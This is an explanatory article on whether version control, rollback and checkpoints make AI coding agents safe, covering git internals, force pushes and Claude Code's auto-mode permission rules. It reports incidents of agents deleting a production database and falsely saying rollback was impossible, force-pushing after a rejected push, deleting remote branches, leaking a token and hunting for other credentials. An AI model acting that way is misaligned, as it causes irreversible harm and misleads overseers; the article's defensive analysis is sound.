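# Reversibility as the safeguard for AI coding agents: version control, rollback and the actions they cannot undo

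## Why undo matters for coding agents

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls external services to complete a software task. Coding agents make mistakes, but some are easy to undo because most software projects keep a history of saved versions, and a developer can return to an earlier one. Developers and the companies that sell coding agents often give this as a reason to let the agents work with little supervision. Whether it is a good reason depends on how much of an agent's work the history covers and what happens to the rest.

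OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes the agent's work as a loop. The program sends the developer's request to a language model, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for (such as reading a file, editing it or running a command) and returns to the model, until the task is complete or the developer cancels it. In one of the manual's sample requests, a user switches on "Enable alerts" on a settings screen, clicks Save and sees "Saved", but the switch is off again after a refresh. The developer gives the agent the steps to reproduce the bug and asks for a minimal fix, with a regression test if feasible. The agent should reproduce the bug, propose a patch and run the project's checks. This is a bounded coding task, with a stated goal, one repository and a given set of tools.

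A repository is a folder whose changes a version-control program, usually git, can track. A commit is a snapshot of the tracked files, with a pointer to the commit or commits before it. A branch is a separate line of commits where a developer can try changes without affecting the main version. A remote is a copy of the repository on another machine, usually a shared server such as GitHub.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversible actions

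Undoing an action can mean restoration or compensation. Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. If an agent garbles a configuration file, for example, the developer can bring back the last committed version. Compensation is a further action that offsets an effect without erasing it. If an agent tests a payment form on the live system and charges a real customer, it can issue a refund, but the charge and the refund both stay on the customer's statement. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the effect, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's photographs.

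Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, express nearly the same division in algebra. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, meaning that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ has the same effect as doing nothing. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leads to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. They conclude that the cost of taking an action back depends on the action and the tools, not on the agent's skill, so even a better planner cannot unsend an email. This follows directly from the definitions, so it is more a clarification than a discovery. Even an exact inverse does not recover the time and computing already used.

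How an action is classified depends on what counts as "acceptable". Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which proposes a five-level scale of reversibility for agents' actions, classes the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The first view seems right for an email with the wrong meeting time, and the second for an email containing somebody's medical record.

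Waghmare and Sufi also set out what exact restoration requires:

- A full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history or in a copy that someone made before the action.
- The person or agent undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. IBM's coding agent Bob takes a snapshot before it modifies a file, but IBM notes that it doesn't automatically take one before it runs a command, which can also overwrite files. An audit log may hold the full contents of every deleted row, but a developer without permission to write to the table can't use it to restore them. And if an agent publishes an unreleased price list, taking the page down restores the website, but anyone who read the list still knows the prices.

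### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on undo seldom appears as an argument. Pieces of it turn up in documentation and blog posts, and what follows is a reconstruction from those pieces:

1. Nearly all effects of a bounded coding task fall on recorded state.
2. People can restore that state cheaply.
3. They notice mistakes while restoring is still cheap.
4. The agent cannot destroy the record.

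A task that can be undone requires less trust in the agent than one that can't. This comparison doesn't establish how reliable the agent is or how much trust the task still requires.

Spacebrr, a small vendor, comes closest to stating the full argument in a short post, *what ai agents can't do to your repo* (2026). The company writes that every change its agents make is a commit, that a developer can revert any commit, and that the agents cannot delete branches or force push (make a remote branch point to a new history even where this drops existing commits). *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper* (2026), a commentary on coding tools, contrasts trust in the model's accuracy with trust in people's ability to recover from mistakes. It reports that Amjad Masad, chief executive of the programming platform Replit, takes the second side, arguing that agents will make mistakes and so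 must run on infrastructure where every operation is reversible.

One measurement supports the first premise, though less strongly than it appears to. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had the company's model Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as one file edit) from customers' agents. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. However, the classifier could not tell live actions from simulated ones, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long runs of file edits. The rate per task could also be much higher than the rate per call. If irreversible calls were spread evenly across all work, a task of 100 calls would have a slightly better than even chance of containing at least one. They are almost certainly concentrated in jobs such as writing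 to customers, so the rate for confined repository work is probably much lower, although the 0.8% figure does not establish this.

Practitioners are confident about the second premise. In a passage about merging branches in *Using Git with coding agents*, the programmer Willison writes that "everything in git can always be undone", so trying new things carries minimal risk. OpenAI suggests that Codex users make git checkpoints before and after each task so they can revert easily. This confidence is about right for undoing a whole task, but undoing part of one can be slow even when every edit is reversible. A contributor to the blog of goose (2025), another agent, describes spending hours in 70 files to remove a single "helpful" adjustment.

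The third premise concerns people's ability to catch an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's researchers point out that this is easier in software because it is comparatively easy to test and review before release. They also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience with Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. They have moved from checking actions beforehand to catching mistakes as they happen, and the argument depends on their doing this well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies letting edits inside the project through without a safety check by saying they are "reviewable via version control", but being able to review edits doesn't guarantee that anyone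 will. *Make AI More Accurate, or Make Mistakes Cheaper* starts from a familiar case in which the agent changes 14 files in one turn and the developer has no time to read the changes.

Git alone does not guarantee the fourth premise, which spacebrr secures by withholding permissions. Willison himself stresses that a repository's history can be changed and that coding agents are very good at rewriting it. Karakun (2026) reports that an agent whose push was rejected immediately retried with a plain force push, though it overwrote only its own earlier commit.

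### One bug fix, with and without a production password

The settings bug is a case that fits the premises well. The chip maker Espressif's *AI agent coding for ESP-IDF workshop* recommends that the developer first look for unfinished changes, understand or commit them, and then give the agent a branch. Suppose the developer does this, and the agent's fix makes alerts save correctly but also makes the user's language setting disappear.

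The damage is limited to two or three tracked files, and the developer can drop the branch in seconds. Before merging anything, she can check the work using the reproduction steps, the tests and a short diff (a listing of the changed lines). If the agent has no right to change the main branch on the remote, it cannot alter the good version there. The three requirements for restoration are also met, because the earlier commit is complete, the branch is hers to overwrite, and no customer has run the new code. She has lost some time and the money spent on computing, so she needs very little confidence in the agent to give it this job.

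The same request can change customers' data if the password for the live production database is in a file that the agent can read. *How to Safely Use AI Coding Agents in a Real Codebase*, from travis.media, says an agent doesn't need production database access to write a feature, but such passwords do get left in files. While looking for the reason the switch resets, the agent could connect to the live database, find blank values in the alerts column, and set them all to "off".

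The scenario is invented but plausible. Anthropic's internal log of incidents with its agents includes attempted migrations (scripted changes to the structure or contents of a database) on a production database. In another incident, an agent hit an authentication error and searched configuration files for other credentials.

Dropping the branch now removes the new code but leaves the database as the agent left it, so the first premise fails. How easy the database is to restore depends on whether a recent backup exists, who is allowed to use it, and what customers have changed since. The third premise is also in doubt, because the damage is in the database and a reviewer who reads every line of the diff will find nothing wrong. The first sign may be a complaint. Depending on what else the password allows, the agent might also be able to delete the tables where the company logs its own changes.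 The last requirement for restoration fails even with a backup, because some customers have already missed alerts, and correcting the column today cannot deliver last night's alerts on time.

A live database can be restored if someone has arranged beforehand for its state to be recorded. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the company SaaStr, during a code freeze, and then reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* credits the recovery to Replit's checkpoints, which are saved copies of earlier work. According to Replit's *checkpoints and rollbacks*, these now include database contents as well as code. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent, because the confusion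 that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, identifies rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments or deletions as rarer still.

A defender of the argument could correctly reply that, by the definition, the second task was never bounded, because the password took the agent outside the repository. But that means the first task was bounded partly because the agent had no password. A developer who trusts git without checking which credentials the agent can reach is assuming that none of them would take it outside the repository.

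### How reversible and how severe

Even when an action can be reversed exactly, it can do harm before anyone reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action that can be compensated for can still do serious harm, use up time or affect people first. Outages are the standard example in software. An agent might change one line of configuration and take down an online shop. A developer can restore the line perfectly in a minute, but if the team needs three hours to find it, the shop loses three hours of orders.

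As a rough formula, the total harm from a mistake is *h* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *r*, where *h* is the harm per hour, *t*₁ the time until somebody notices, *t*₂ the time the repair takes, and *r* the harm that remains afterwards. A good undo mechanism shrinks *t*₂ and, where restoration is exact, brings *r* close to zero. It does not change *h* or *t*₁, which is covered under the third premise. For the shop, a monitor that raised the alarm within five minutes would have helped far more than a faster way to restore the file.

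An action that is easier to undo can also be riskier. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of customers' tool calls from 1 to 10, a group of calls that sent automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, while a group that deployed bug fixes and patches to production web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic treats these scores as comparative indicators, not measurements, but only the comparison matters here. A team can usually roll back a patch but can't unsend a reminder, so a developer who judged actions only by whether she could undo them would allow the patch and block the reminder, despite the patch's higher risk rating.

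## What git can restore, and what a force push removes

Teams usually roll back a patch by restoring the earlier code from git, which can recover any committed version as long as at least one copy of the repository still holds the commit. An agent can do lasting damage by destroying uncommitted work, or by removing commits from the shared copy without anyone noticing in time.

### How git stores a project

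Git stores a project's history as objects. In Git's description of its data model, a blob holds the contents of one file, and a tree lists the files in one directory with the name, type and blob of each. A commit records an author, a time and a message, and points to the tree for the project's top directory and to its parent, the commit before it.

Every object has an ID, a long string that git computes as a cryptographic hash of the object's type and contents, so changing a single character in a file produces a different ID. Git never changes an object after writing it. If a developer "amends" a commit, git writes a new commit with the same parent and leaves the old one alone. Each commit covers the whole project, but unchanged files keep their existing blobs, so a commit that changes 2 files in a project of 1,000 adds 2 blobs and reuses 998.

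This design makes git very good at restoration in the strict sense. When an agent garbles a file and commits it, git stores the garbled version as a new blob and leaves the old blob unchanged. A developer can also check that she has restored a project exactly, because two identical trees have the same ID. This guarantee covers names, contents and a few properties, such as whether a file is executable, but not empty folders or who owns a file.

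A branch is a name for a commit. When a developer commits on the branch `main`, git writes the new commit and moves `main` to it. Moving `main` to a different commit doesn't alter any commit, but git may eventually delete commits that no name leads to.

An edit starts in the working files, the ordinary files on disk. `git add` stores a copy of the edited file as a blob and lists it in the staging area, and `git commit` turns that list into a tree and a commit. The committed, staged and on-disk versions of a file can therefore all differ.

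Git also keeps a reflog, a log of where each branch pointed earlier. Every time a branch moves, git adds an entry with the commit's ID, the time and a short message. The reflog covers only moves in the local copy of the repository, and git does not share it with remotes. The local copy also has remote-tracking branches, such as `origin/main`, which record where each remote branch pointed at the last contact. Running `git fetch` updates them, but they can be out of date between fetches.

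### Undoing two bad commits

Suppose `main` contains commits A, B and C when an agent starts work. The agent adds D, which removes the email check from a sign-up form, and E, which deletes the test that now fails.

```
A ← B ← C ← D ← E   (main)
```

The developer wants the project back as it was at C. If she uses `git revert` on E and then on D, git adds two new commits that undo their changes. The history now has seven commits, and the tree in the last one has the same ID as the tree in C, so the tracked files are exactly as they were at C. D and E stay in the history, so she can still use them to find out what went wrong. Anyone else with access can read them too, which is a problem if D contained a password.

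Revert suits a shared branch because colleagues who already have D and E just receive two more commits. But if somebody has since added a commit F that relies on D, reverting D may conflict with F, or succeed without a conflict and leave F broken.

The alternative is `git reset`, which moves `main` back to C and adds nothing. What happens to the files depends on the mode, according to Git's manual:

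- `--soft` moves the branch only. The agent's changes are still in the files and in the staging area.
- `--mixed`, the default, also resets the staging area. The agent's changes are still in the files.
- `--hard` makes the staging area and the tracked files match C, and discards any uncommitted edits to those files.
- `--keep` also brings the files back to C, but stops if a file it would have to change contains uncommitted edits.

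`git reset C` leaves all of the agent's changes on disk, though a developer may assume they are gone. For undoing an agent's commits, `--keep` is usually a better choice than `--hard`. Both give the same result when the developer has no uncommitted work, but `--keep` stops if the reset would overwrite it.

After the reset, `git log` shows only A, B and C. The manual uses a hard reset as its example of how to "undo commits permanently", but D and E remain in the object store and the reflog still lists them. If the agent had pushed them, the remote has them too, and git will reject the developer's next ordinary push because it would move the remote branch backwards. She would need a force push to make the remote match, and anyone who has pulled D and E would still have them. The manual warns against resetting commits that other people have.

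The reflog is useful when C is hard to find. If the agent had amended C instead of adding to it, C would no longer appear in `git log`, but `git reflog main` would still list it. In the original example, `main@{2}` means "where `main` was two moves ago", which is C, so `git reset --keep main@{2}` returns `main` to C. The reflog can also recover the commits that the reset removed from `main`. If the developer finds that E contained a useful fix before `main` moves again, `git branch rescue main@{1}` creates a branch at E, which also preserves D because E points to it.

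These rescues have a time limit. By default, git removes reflog entries after 90 days, or after 30 days if they lead to commits that the branch no longer contains, such as D and E. Once no branch, tag or reflog entry leads to a commit, git's garbage collection (its routine cleanup) may delete it if the object is more than two weeks old. That age is measured from the date on the stored object, so the two weeks have usually passed by the time the reflog entries expire. If the developer resets `main` on 1 March, the reflog protects D and E until 31 March, and the next cleanup after that could delete them.

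Some everyday git commands start the cleanup when the repository has accumulated about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs (files in which git bundles objects together), so in a quiet project D and E could survive for many months. Anyone with access to the repository, including an agent that can run shell commands, can change the time limits to "never" or "now". Such an agent could expire the reflog and prune the unreachable objects in two commands, so a local repository does not meet the fourth premise, that the agent cannot destroy the record. An agent would rarely have a reason to do this, but it might do so to free disk space or remove a password from the history.

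### Work that git never recorded

Besides commits, a project folder usually contains work that git has never stored, and the commands that undo an agent's changes can destroy that work.

Suppose the developer has uncommitted work in the folder when she starts the agent. She has an hour of unfinished, unstaged edits in `settings.py`, which git tracks. She has also written a new file, `test_alerts.py`, which is untracked because she hasn't added it to git yet. A third file, `.env`, holds passwords for her local setup. It is listed in the project's `.gitignore` so that git leaves it out, as is common for passwords, local databases and build output.

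The agent tries a fix, makes a mess and runs `git reset --hard` to get back to a clean start. This removes both its own changes and the developer's hour of edits. The reflog cannot restore those edits because it lists commits, and nobody had committed them. The reset leaves `test_alerts.py` and `.env` in place in this case, although a hard reset also deletes any untracked file in the way of a tracked file it has to write.

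A test still fails, and the agent suspects an outdated build file. It runs `git clean -xfd`, which deletes files that Git does not track. According to Git's manual, `-f` is the confirmation the command requires by default, `-d` extends it to untracked folders, and `-x` extends it to ignored files. One documented use of `-x` is to create a pristine directory for testing a clean build, which is the agent's purpose here. The command deletes the build output, along with `test_alerts.py` and `.env`, two files that Git has no copy of.

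A dry run with `-n` would have listed both files without deleting them. Leaving out `-x` would have saved `.env` but not the new test. Replacing it with `-X`, which removes only ignored files, would have saved only the test. The command does not delete other git repositories inside the folder unless the user gives `-f` twice.

Some of this work may be recoverable with luck. If the developer had run `git add settings.py` beforehand, git would have stored that version as a blob, and `git fsck --lost-found` could find it, without its file name, until the cleanup removed it. Graphite, a company that sells code-review tools, suggests looking in the editor's local history or trying file-recovery software after a hard reset. It also suggests the reflog, but this is misleading for uncommitted edits because the reflog helps only with commits that the reset dropped.

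Uncommitted work can survive a reset if `git stash` runs first. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy reported that the code editor Cursor had run these commands during an agent session and that he had lost all his uncommitted changes. A reply on the company's forum called it an apparent bug in which an internal operation ran destructive git commands without asking, and said he should be able to recover the changes with `git stash pop`. The command `git stash` saves uncommitted edits as a commit before clearing them from the files, so a reset that follows it destroys much less than a reset alone. By default, `git stash` does not save untracked or ignored files.

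The best protection is to commit unfinished work before the agent starts, as Espressif's workshop advises. Git's manual has an example of a similar temporary commit in a different setting, with the message "snapshot WIP" (work in progress). The example uses `git commit -a`, which includes only tracked files, so the developer would have to add `test_alerts.py` separately. Ignored files need a backup outside git. Committing `.env` would protect it from deletion but also put the passwords in the history.

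### A force push that drops a colleague's commit

Local mistakes affect one copy of the repository. A force push changes the copy that the whole team uses.

Suppose the remote's `main` is at commit B when an agent fetches it. A colleague then commits C on top of B and pushes. Without fetching again, the agent commits D on top of B.

```
remote:         A ← B ← C
agent's copy:   A ← B ← D
```

The agent's ordinary push fails because D does not descend from C. Git accepts only a "fast-forward" update to a branch, in which the new commit descends from the one already there. The agent should fetch C, combine it with D by a merge or a rebase (replaying D on top of C), and push the result. Instead, it runs `git push --force`, which turns off the check. The remote's `main` moves to D, and C disappears from the shared branch.

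adamj.eu's *Git* (2023) warns that a force push removes other people's new commits without any indication. That is true for the colleague, who gets no message. The person or program that pushes does get a small hint, because git prints a line starting with a plus sign that contains the old and new commit IDs. The log of the agent's session may therefore contain the ID of C, which is worth knowing when somebody has to find it again.

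Who can recover C depends on which copies of the repository ever received it:

- The colleague can. Her local `main` still points to C, and git never deletes commits that a branch leads to, so she can keep it indefinitely and push it again after combining it with D.
- Anyone else who fetched between her push and the agent's has it as well. When they next fetch, `origin/main` moves to D and C remains in the reflog for that remote-tracking branch, by default for 30 days.
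- The developer who runs the agent cannot recover it from her own copy, because her copy never contained C. Its reflog shows `origin/main` going from B straight to D.
- The server still has the object for a while. A standard git server keeps no reflog unless somebody has turned it on, so only the two-week rule for unreachable objects protects C there, and retrieving it may take an administrator.

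Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for exact restoration are not met here. A full record of C exists, but the person who caused the damage doesn't have it and needs a colleague's help. This is usually a small problem in a team of five who talk every day, but a larger one if C came from another agent on a temporary cloud machine that shut down after the push, because the server may then have the only copy.

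The colleague can also lose C from her branch without noticing if she runs `git pull --rebase` instead of a plain merge, which would keep C. Git compares her branch with the reflog of `origin/main` and, because C used to be on the remote and is no longer there, can treat it as deliberately removed. It then leaves C out and moves her `main` to D, so C remains only in her reflogs, where the 30-day limit also applies.

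#### What `--force-with-lease` checks

A safer kind of force push, `--force-with-lease`, succeeds only if the remote branch still matches the local repository's last record of it. In the example, the agent's `origin/main is at B` and the real branch is at C, so the push fails and C stays on the remote branch. Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, describes a case where Alice pushes a commit while Bob is rebasing, and `--force-with-lease` stops Bob from overwriting her commit.

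The check compares only the two positions, not whether D includes C. If anything runs `git fetch` after the colleague's push, `origin/main` moves to C, the two positions match, and the lease lets the agent overwrite C. Git's manual warns that the option "interacts very badly" with anything that fetches in the background, as some editors do. An agent could also defeat the check itself if it responded to the rejected push by fetching to see what changed, failed to integrate C, and retried with `--force-with-lease`, which would now succeed. This is plausible because the agent in Karakun's account answered a rejected push with an immediate force push.

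The `--force-if-includes` option covers much of this gap. It allows the push only if the latest commit on the remote-tracking branch also appears somewhere in the history that the local branch's reflog records. The agent has fetched C but never put it on its own `main`, so the push fails. adamj.eu recommends using the two options together, reasoning that somebody who has checked out a commit will have considered it. That assurance is weaker for an agent, which might pull C, reset to B because a test fails, and then commit D. C would still be in the reflog, so the push would succeed and remove C from the remote branch.

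The most precise form of the option specifies the expected commit. `git push --force-with-lease=main:B` succeeds only if the remote's `main` is at B, even if `origin/main` has changed in the meantime. According to Git's manual, the other forms are still experimental, and `--force-if-includes` has no effect when used alone or with an explicit expected commit. A script therefore can't rely on that flag alone for protection.

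#### Protected branches and server retention

These options work only if the agent chooses them, whereas a server setting applies regardless. The owner of a git server can turn on `receive.denyNonFastForwards`, which rejects forced updates, or install a script that checks each push. According to the manual, forcing cannot override a remote that is set to deny a push. GitHub and GitLab offer similar controls, called protected branches. If `main` is protected this way, the agent's force push fails and C stays in place.

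The protection covers only the branches the rule names. Many teams protect `main` but leave working branches open, where unmerged work usually is. According to the manual, `--force` applies to everything the push includes, so with certain settings it can overwrite branches other than the current one. An agent with an administrator's credentials might also be able to turn the protection off.

The server's retention settings affect how long a mistake can be repaired. With git's defaults, a server could delete C in the first cleanup after C is two weeks old. An administrator can lengthen this period or keep a log of every push, and a nightly server backup taken between the two pushes would preserve C. Hosting companies set their own rules, so a team that relies on one should find out how long it keeps unreachable commits and who can retrieve them.

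### Deleting a remote branch

An agent can delete a branch on the remote with `git push origin --delete feature`, or with the less obvious `git push origin :feature`. Git requires the `--force` flag for an update that drops commits, but it allows deletions without `--force` unless the server's settings or scripts forbid them. A rule that blocks only forced pushes would therefore let an agent delete the whole branch. Setting `receive.denyDeletes` to true on the git server blocks deletions.

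The consequences depend mostly on whether somebody had already merged the branch. If `feature` was merged into `main`, all its commits are still there and only the name is gone, so anyone with push permission can restore it exactly with one command. If nobody had merged it, its commits are in the same position as C after the force push. Whoever wrote them still has them on a local branch, and the server holds them as unreachable objects that it may delete after two weeks.

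A deleted unmerged branch is harder to recover than an overwritten commit, for two reasons. First, when git deletes a branch it prints the branch's name but not the ID of its last commit, so the agent's session log is less useful for recovery. Second, colleagues who had fetched `feature` without checking it out keep their remote-tracking copy, `origin/feature`, only until they run `git fetch --prune`. That command deletes copies of branches that no longer exist on the remote, along with their reflogs. The commits then lose their 30-day protection, and the next cleanup can delete any that are more than two weeks old.

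A team that realises what has happened should therefore first ask everyone to stop pruning and look for `origin/feature`. Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents includes the deletion of remote branches.

### Checkpoints that agent products add

Agents change files much faster than most people commit them, and many products now save extra copies. A common design is a shadow repository, a second git store separate from the project's own history. Google's *Checkpointing* describes the one in Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal. When a user approves a file edit, the program commits a snapshot of the project to a repository in the user's home directory before applying it. It also saves the conversation and the proposed edit. The command `/restore` brings back the files and the conversation, then offers the edit again. Because the snapshot includes uncommitted work, it can recover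 edits that ordinary git would have lost.

#### What they capture

Products differ most in how they treat shell commands. Cline, another coding agent, saves the project's state after every tool use, including commands, so its record includes any changes a command makes to the project's files. Anthropic's Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt but tracks only the changes its own file-editing tools make, so rewinding does not restore a file that the agent deleted with `rm`. The checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) and normally miss the developer's manual edits. Anthropic says its kit for building other agents has the same gap for shell commands.

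According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes Agent saves a snapshot before its file tools run and before commands on a fixed list, which includes `rm`, `mv`, `git reset` and `git clean`. The list does not cover a Python script that deletes files. Hermes also takes at most one snapshot per directory in each turn of the conversation, so if the agent writes a good version of a file and then ruins it in the same turn, no snapshot contains the good version.

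Ignored files are a more awkward gap. According to IBM's *Rollback*, snapshots in its agent Bob follow the project's `.gitignore` and also leave out `.env` files, database files, logs, media and build output. This saves disk space and avoids storing passwords in a second place, but it also means the snapshots omit the same ignored files that `git clean -xfd` deletes. The developer who lost her `.env` would not find it there either. Hermes skips any file larger than 10 MB, any directory with more than 50,000 files (not counting excluded folders) and everything inside a container, an isolated environment that many teams use specifically to make agents safer.

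Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy work. IBM warns that restoring overwrites unsaved changes in the workspace. Gemini CLI reverts all the project's files to the snapshot, which would undo any edits the developer had made since. Nous Research handles this more carefully in Hermes, which saves the current state before restoring anything so that the user can reverse the restore. By default, Hermes also skips files that have changed since the agent last wrote them.

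#### Defaults and expiry

A developer may wrongly assume that her agent saves checkpoints. Claude Code, Cline and Kilo save them by default, and Kilo keeps its snapshots in a git repository outside the project. Checkpoints are off by default in Gemini CLI, Hermes, and the command-line versions of IBM's Bob and Tabnine. Nous Research, which makes Hermes, leaves them off because most users never roll back and the storage adds up. Snapshots may be missing even when the feature is on. Tabnine's tool silently makes none if git isn't installed, and Hermes keeps working if a snapshot fails.

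OpenAI has removed the snapshot feature from Codex. Earlier versions saved snapshots as git commits that no branch pointed to, which the code calls "ghost commits". OpenAI first turned the feature off by default, then deleted it in April 2026, leaving an undo function that only reports that it is unavailable. Codex users now depend on their own commits, and OpenAI advises them to make git checkpoints around each task. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists a `/diff` command that shows the agent's changes, including files that git does not yet track. The command helps developers see what to undo, but it does not save earlier versions.

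Checkpoints are also short-lived compared with commits. Claude Code keeps the 100 most recent in a session and deletes the files about 30 days after the session last saved one. Hermes keeps 20 per project and deletes the checkpoints of projects it has not touched for seven days. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, deletes its shadow repository when the session ends. Cursor cleans up checkpoints automatically. According to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, its cloud sessions have no restore button because the changes happen on another machine. Anthropic and Cursor tell users to keep using git for permanent history.

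Most of these stores are on the developer's own computer, often in her home directory, so an agent that runs under her user account can usually delete them as easily as it can delete the project. A second copy on the same disk protects well against a bad edit but poorly against a command that deletes too much.

#### Effects outside the project

Restoring a file snapshot or dropping a branch does not undo an agent's changes to a remote database, a payment it made or a package it published. Replit's checkpoints, however, can include connected databases because the company runs the whole environment.

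Cline's documentation says users can let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing every change, because with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". This is fair for a bad edit to a file in the snapshot, if the developer notices it soon, but wrong for a command that changes a live database. Checkpoints are on by default in both cases.

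## Permission rules that let agents edit freely inside a repository

Claude Code's permission rules treat an edit to a project file differently from a command that could change a live database. In auto mode, the agent edits project files without asking because a developer can review the edits in version control. A second AI model, the classifier, checks most of the agent's other actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

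Claude Code used to ask users to approve most edits and commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic has since extended this to terminal sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions. Many developers therefore rely on the argument that edits can be undone, without having chosen to.

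### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, run at once. So do commands that the user has approved in advance, although auto mode ignores very broad approvals such as "any Python script".
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run at once.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

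The tier depends mainly on which tool the agent uses and where, and much less on the harm the action could do. When the agent fixes the settings bug, reading the code falls in the first tier and patching it in the second. Running the tests goes to the classifier unless the developer has approved that command. Connecting to the production database for the same task also goes to the classifier.

The second tier covers every file in the project directory, whether or not git tracks it, so version control only partly justifies it. If the agent uses its editing tool to overwrite an ignored `.env` file, `git diff` shows nothing and git has no earlier copy. Claude Code's own checkpoints would usually hold the old version, but the developer first has to notice the change. Another mode, `acceptEdits`, is looser in one respect, because it lets commands such as `rm` and `mv` run inside the project without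 a prompt or a classifier check. Neither git nor the checkpoints can restore an untracked file that `rm` deletes.

Some files inside the project are exceptions. Anthropic keeps a list of protected paths, and in auto mode edits to them go to the classifier. The list includes the `.git` folder, which holds the history a developer would use to undo other changes. It also includes files with commands that other programs run automatically, such as the scripts in `.husky`, which can run whenever somebody commits.

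Ordinary source code can also do harm once somebody runs it. In auto mode, for example, the agent can edit a deployment file freely, but by default the classifier blocks it from committing or pushing a change that would send passwords to a new destination when the deployment runs. The classifier has no similar rule for an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong tax rate in the billing code, so the developer has to find that in the diff or with a test.

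### What auto mode blocks by default

Auto mode had more than twenty blocking rules when Anthropic first described it, and the current list is much longer. The table lists some of the defaults and what a team would need to undo each action.

| Action | Default | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a tracked file in the project | Allow | The last committed version |
| Push new commits to the main branch | Allow | A revert, if nothing has acted on the commits |
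| Delete a job that the agent started in this session | Allow | Running the job again |
| Merge a pull request that no human has approved | Block | A revert, if nothing has acted on the merge |
| Force push | Block | Somebody's copy of the dropped commits |
| `git reset --hard` over uncommitted edits | Block | Usually impossible through git |
| Run a migration on a production database | Block | A recent backup and permission to use it |
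| Send confidential data outside | Block | Impossible once somebody has read it |

Reversibility explains most of these defaults, but not the one for merging. A team can revert a merge about as easily as an ordinary push, yet auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request (a proposed set of changes) that nobody has approved. This rule supports the third premise of the undo argument, that people notice mistakes while restoring is still easy. So do the defaults against turning off logging, disabling automated checks and deleting tests that guard security. The blocks on force pushes and hard resets protect the record, as the fourth premise requires, and the blocks on production changes and outgoing data help keep the agent's effects inside the repository, as the first requires. Much of the list therefore enforces conditions that the argument for free editing assumes.

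The rules also depend on who created the job, file or commit. The agent may delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the session, but the classifier blocks it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also may not amend a commit it did not create. This is a sensible shortcut, because nobody loses earlier work when an agent deletes something it just made. It becomes less reliable in a long session, when a colleague may have started using what the agent made.

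A hard reset discards uncommitted edits, so Claude Code runs `git status` before commands like this and gives the classifier the result. A user can lift many of the blocks, but only by giving specific permission. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" is not enough, and the user has to name the branch.

Anthropic originally listed direct pushes to `main` among the actions that Claude Code's auto mode blocks, but it has allowed ordinary pushes much more widely since version 2.1.211. The change fits the undo argument well for teams that release their software by hand, because an ordinary push only adds commits. If a server deploys every new commit on `main` to customers, however, a push can have effects that a revert doesn't remove. Auto mode judges pushes to branches with names like `production` separately, but this may not help a team that deploys from `main`. Rules on the remote, such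 as GitHub's protected branches, still apply.

Some customers let the agent edit code freely but add stricter rules for actions that are hard to undo. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid recursive deletes. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he doesn't want the agent to act for him when he communicates with another person.

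### Three incidents from Anthropic's log

Anthropic gives three main examples from its internal incident log and attributes all of them to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend. Each tests a premise of the argument that agents can safely edit freely because their changes can be undone.

In the first, the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a remote. In the version Anthropic adapted for publication, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only local branches. This case tests the fourth premise, that the agent cannot destroy the record. The damage depends on whether the team had already merged the branches, which Anthropic doesn't say.

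In another case, the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal compute cluster. This tests the first premise, that nearly all effects fall on recorded state, because no commit in the project can remove the copy on the cluster. Deleting the copy does not show that nobody read it. The engineer can compensate by revoking the token and creating a new one.

The third incident involved attempted migrations on a production database. It bears on the second premise, that people can easily restore the affected state, because restoring a live database depends on its backups. Anthropic describes the migrations only as attempted, so they may have done no damage.

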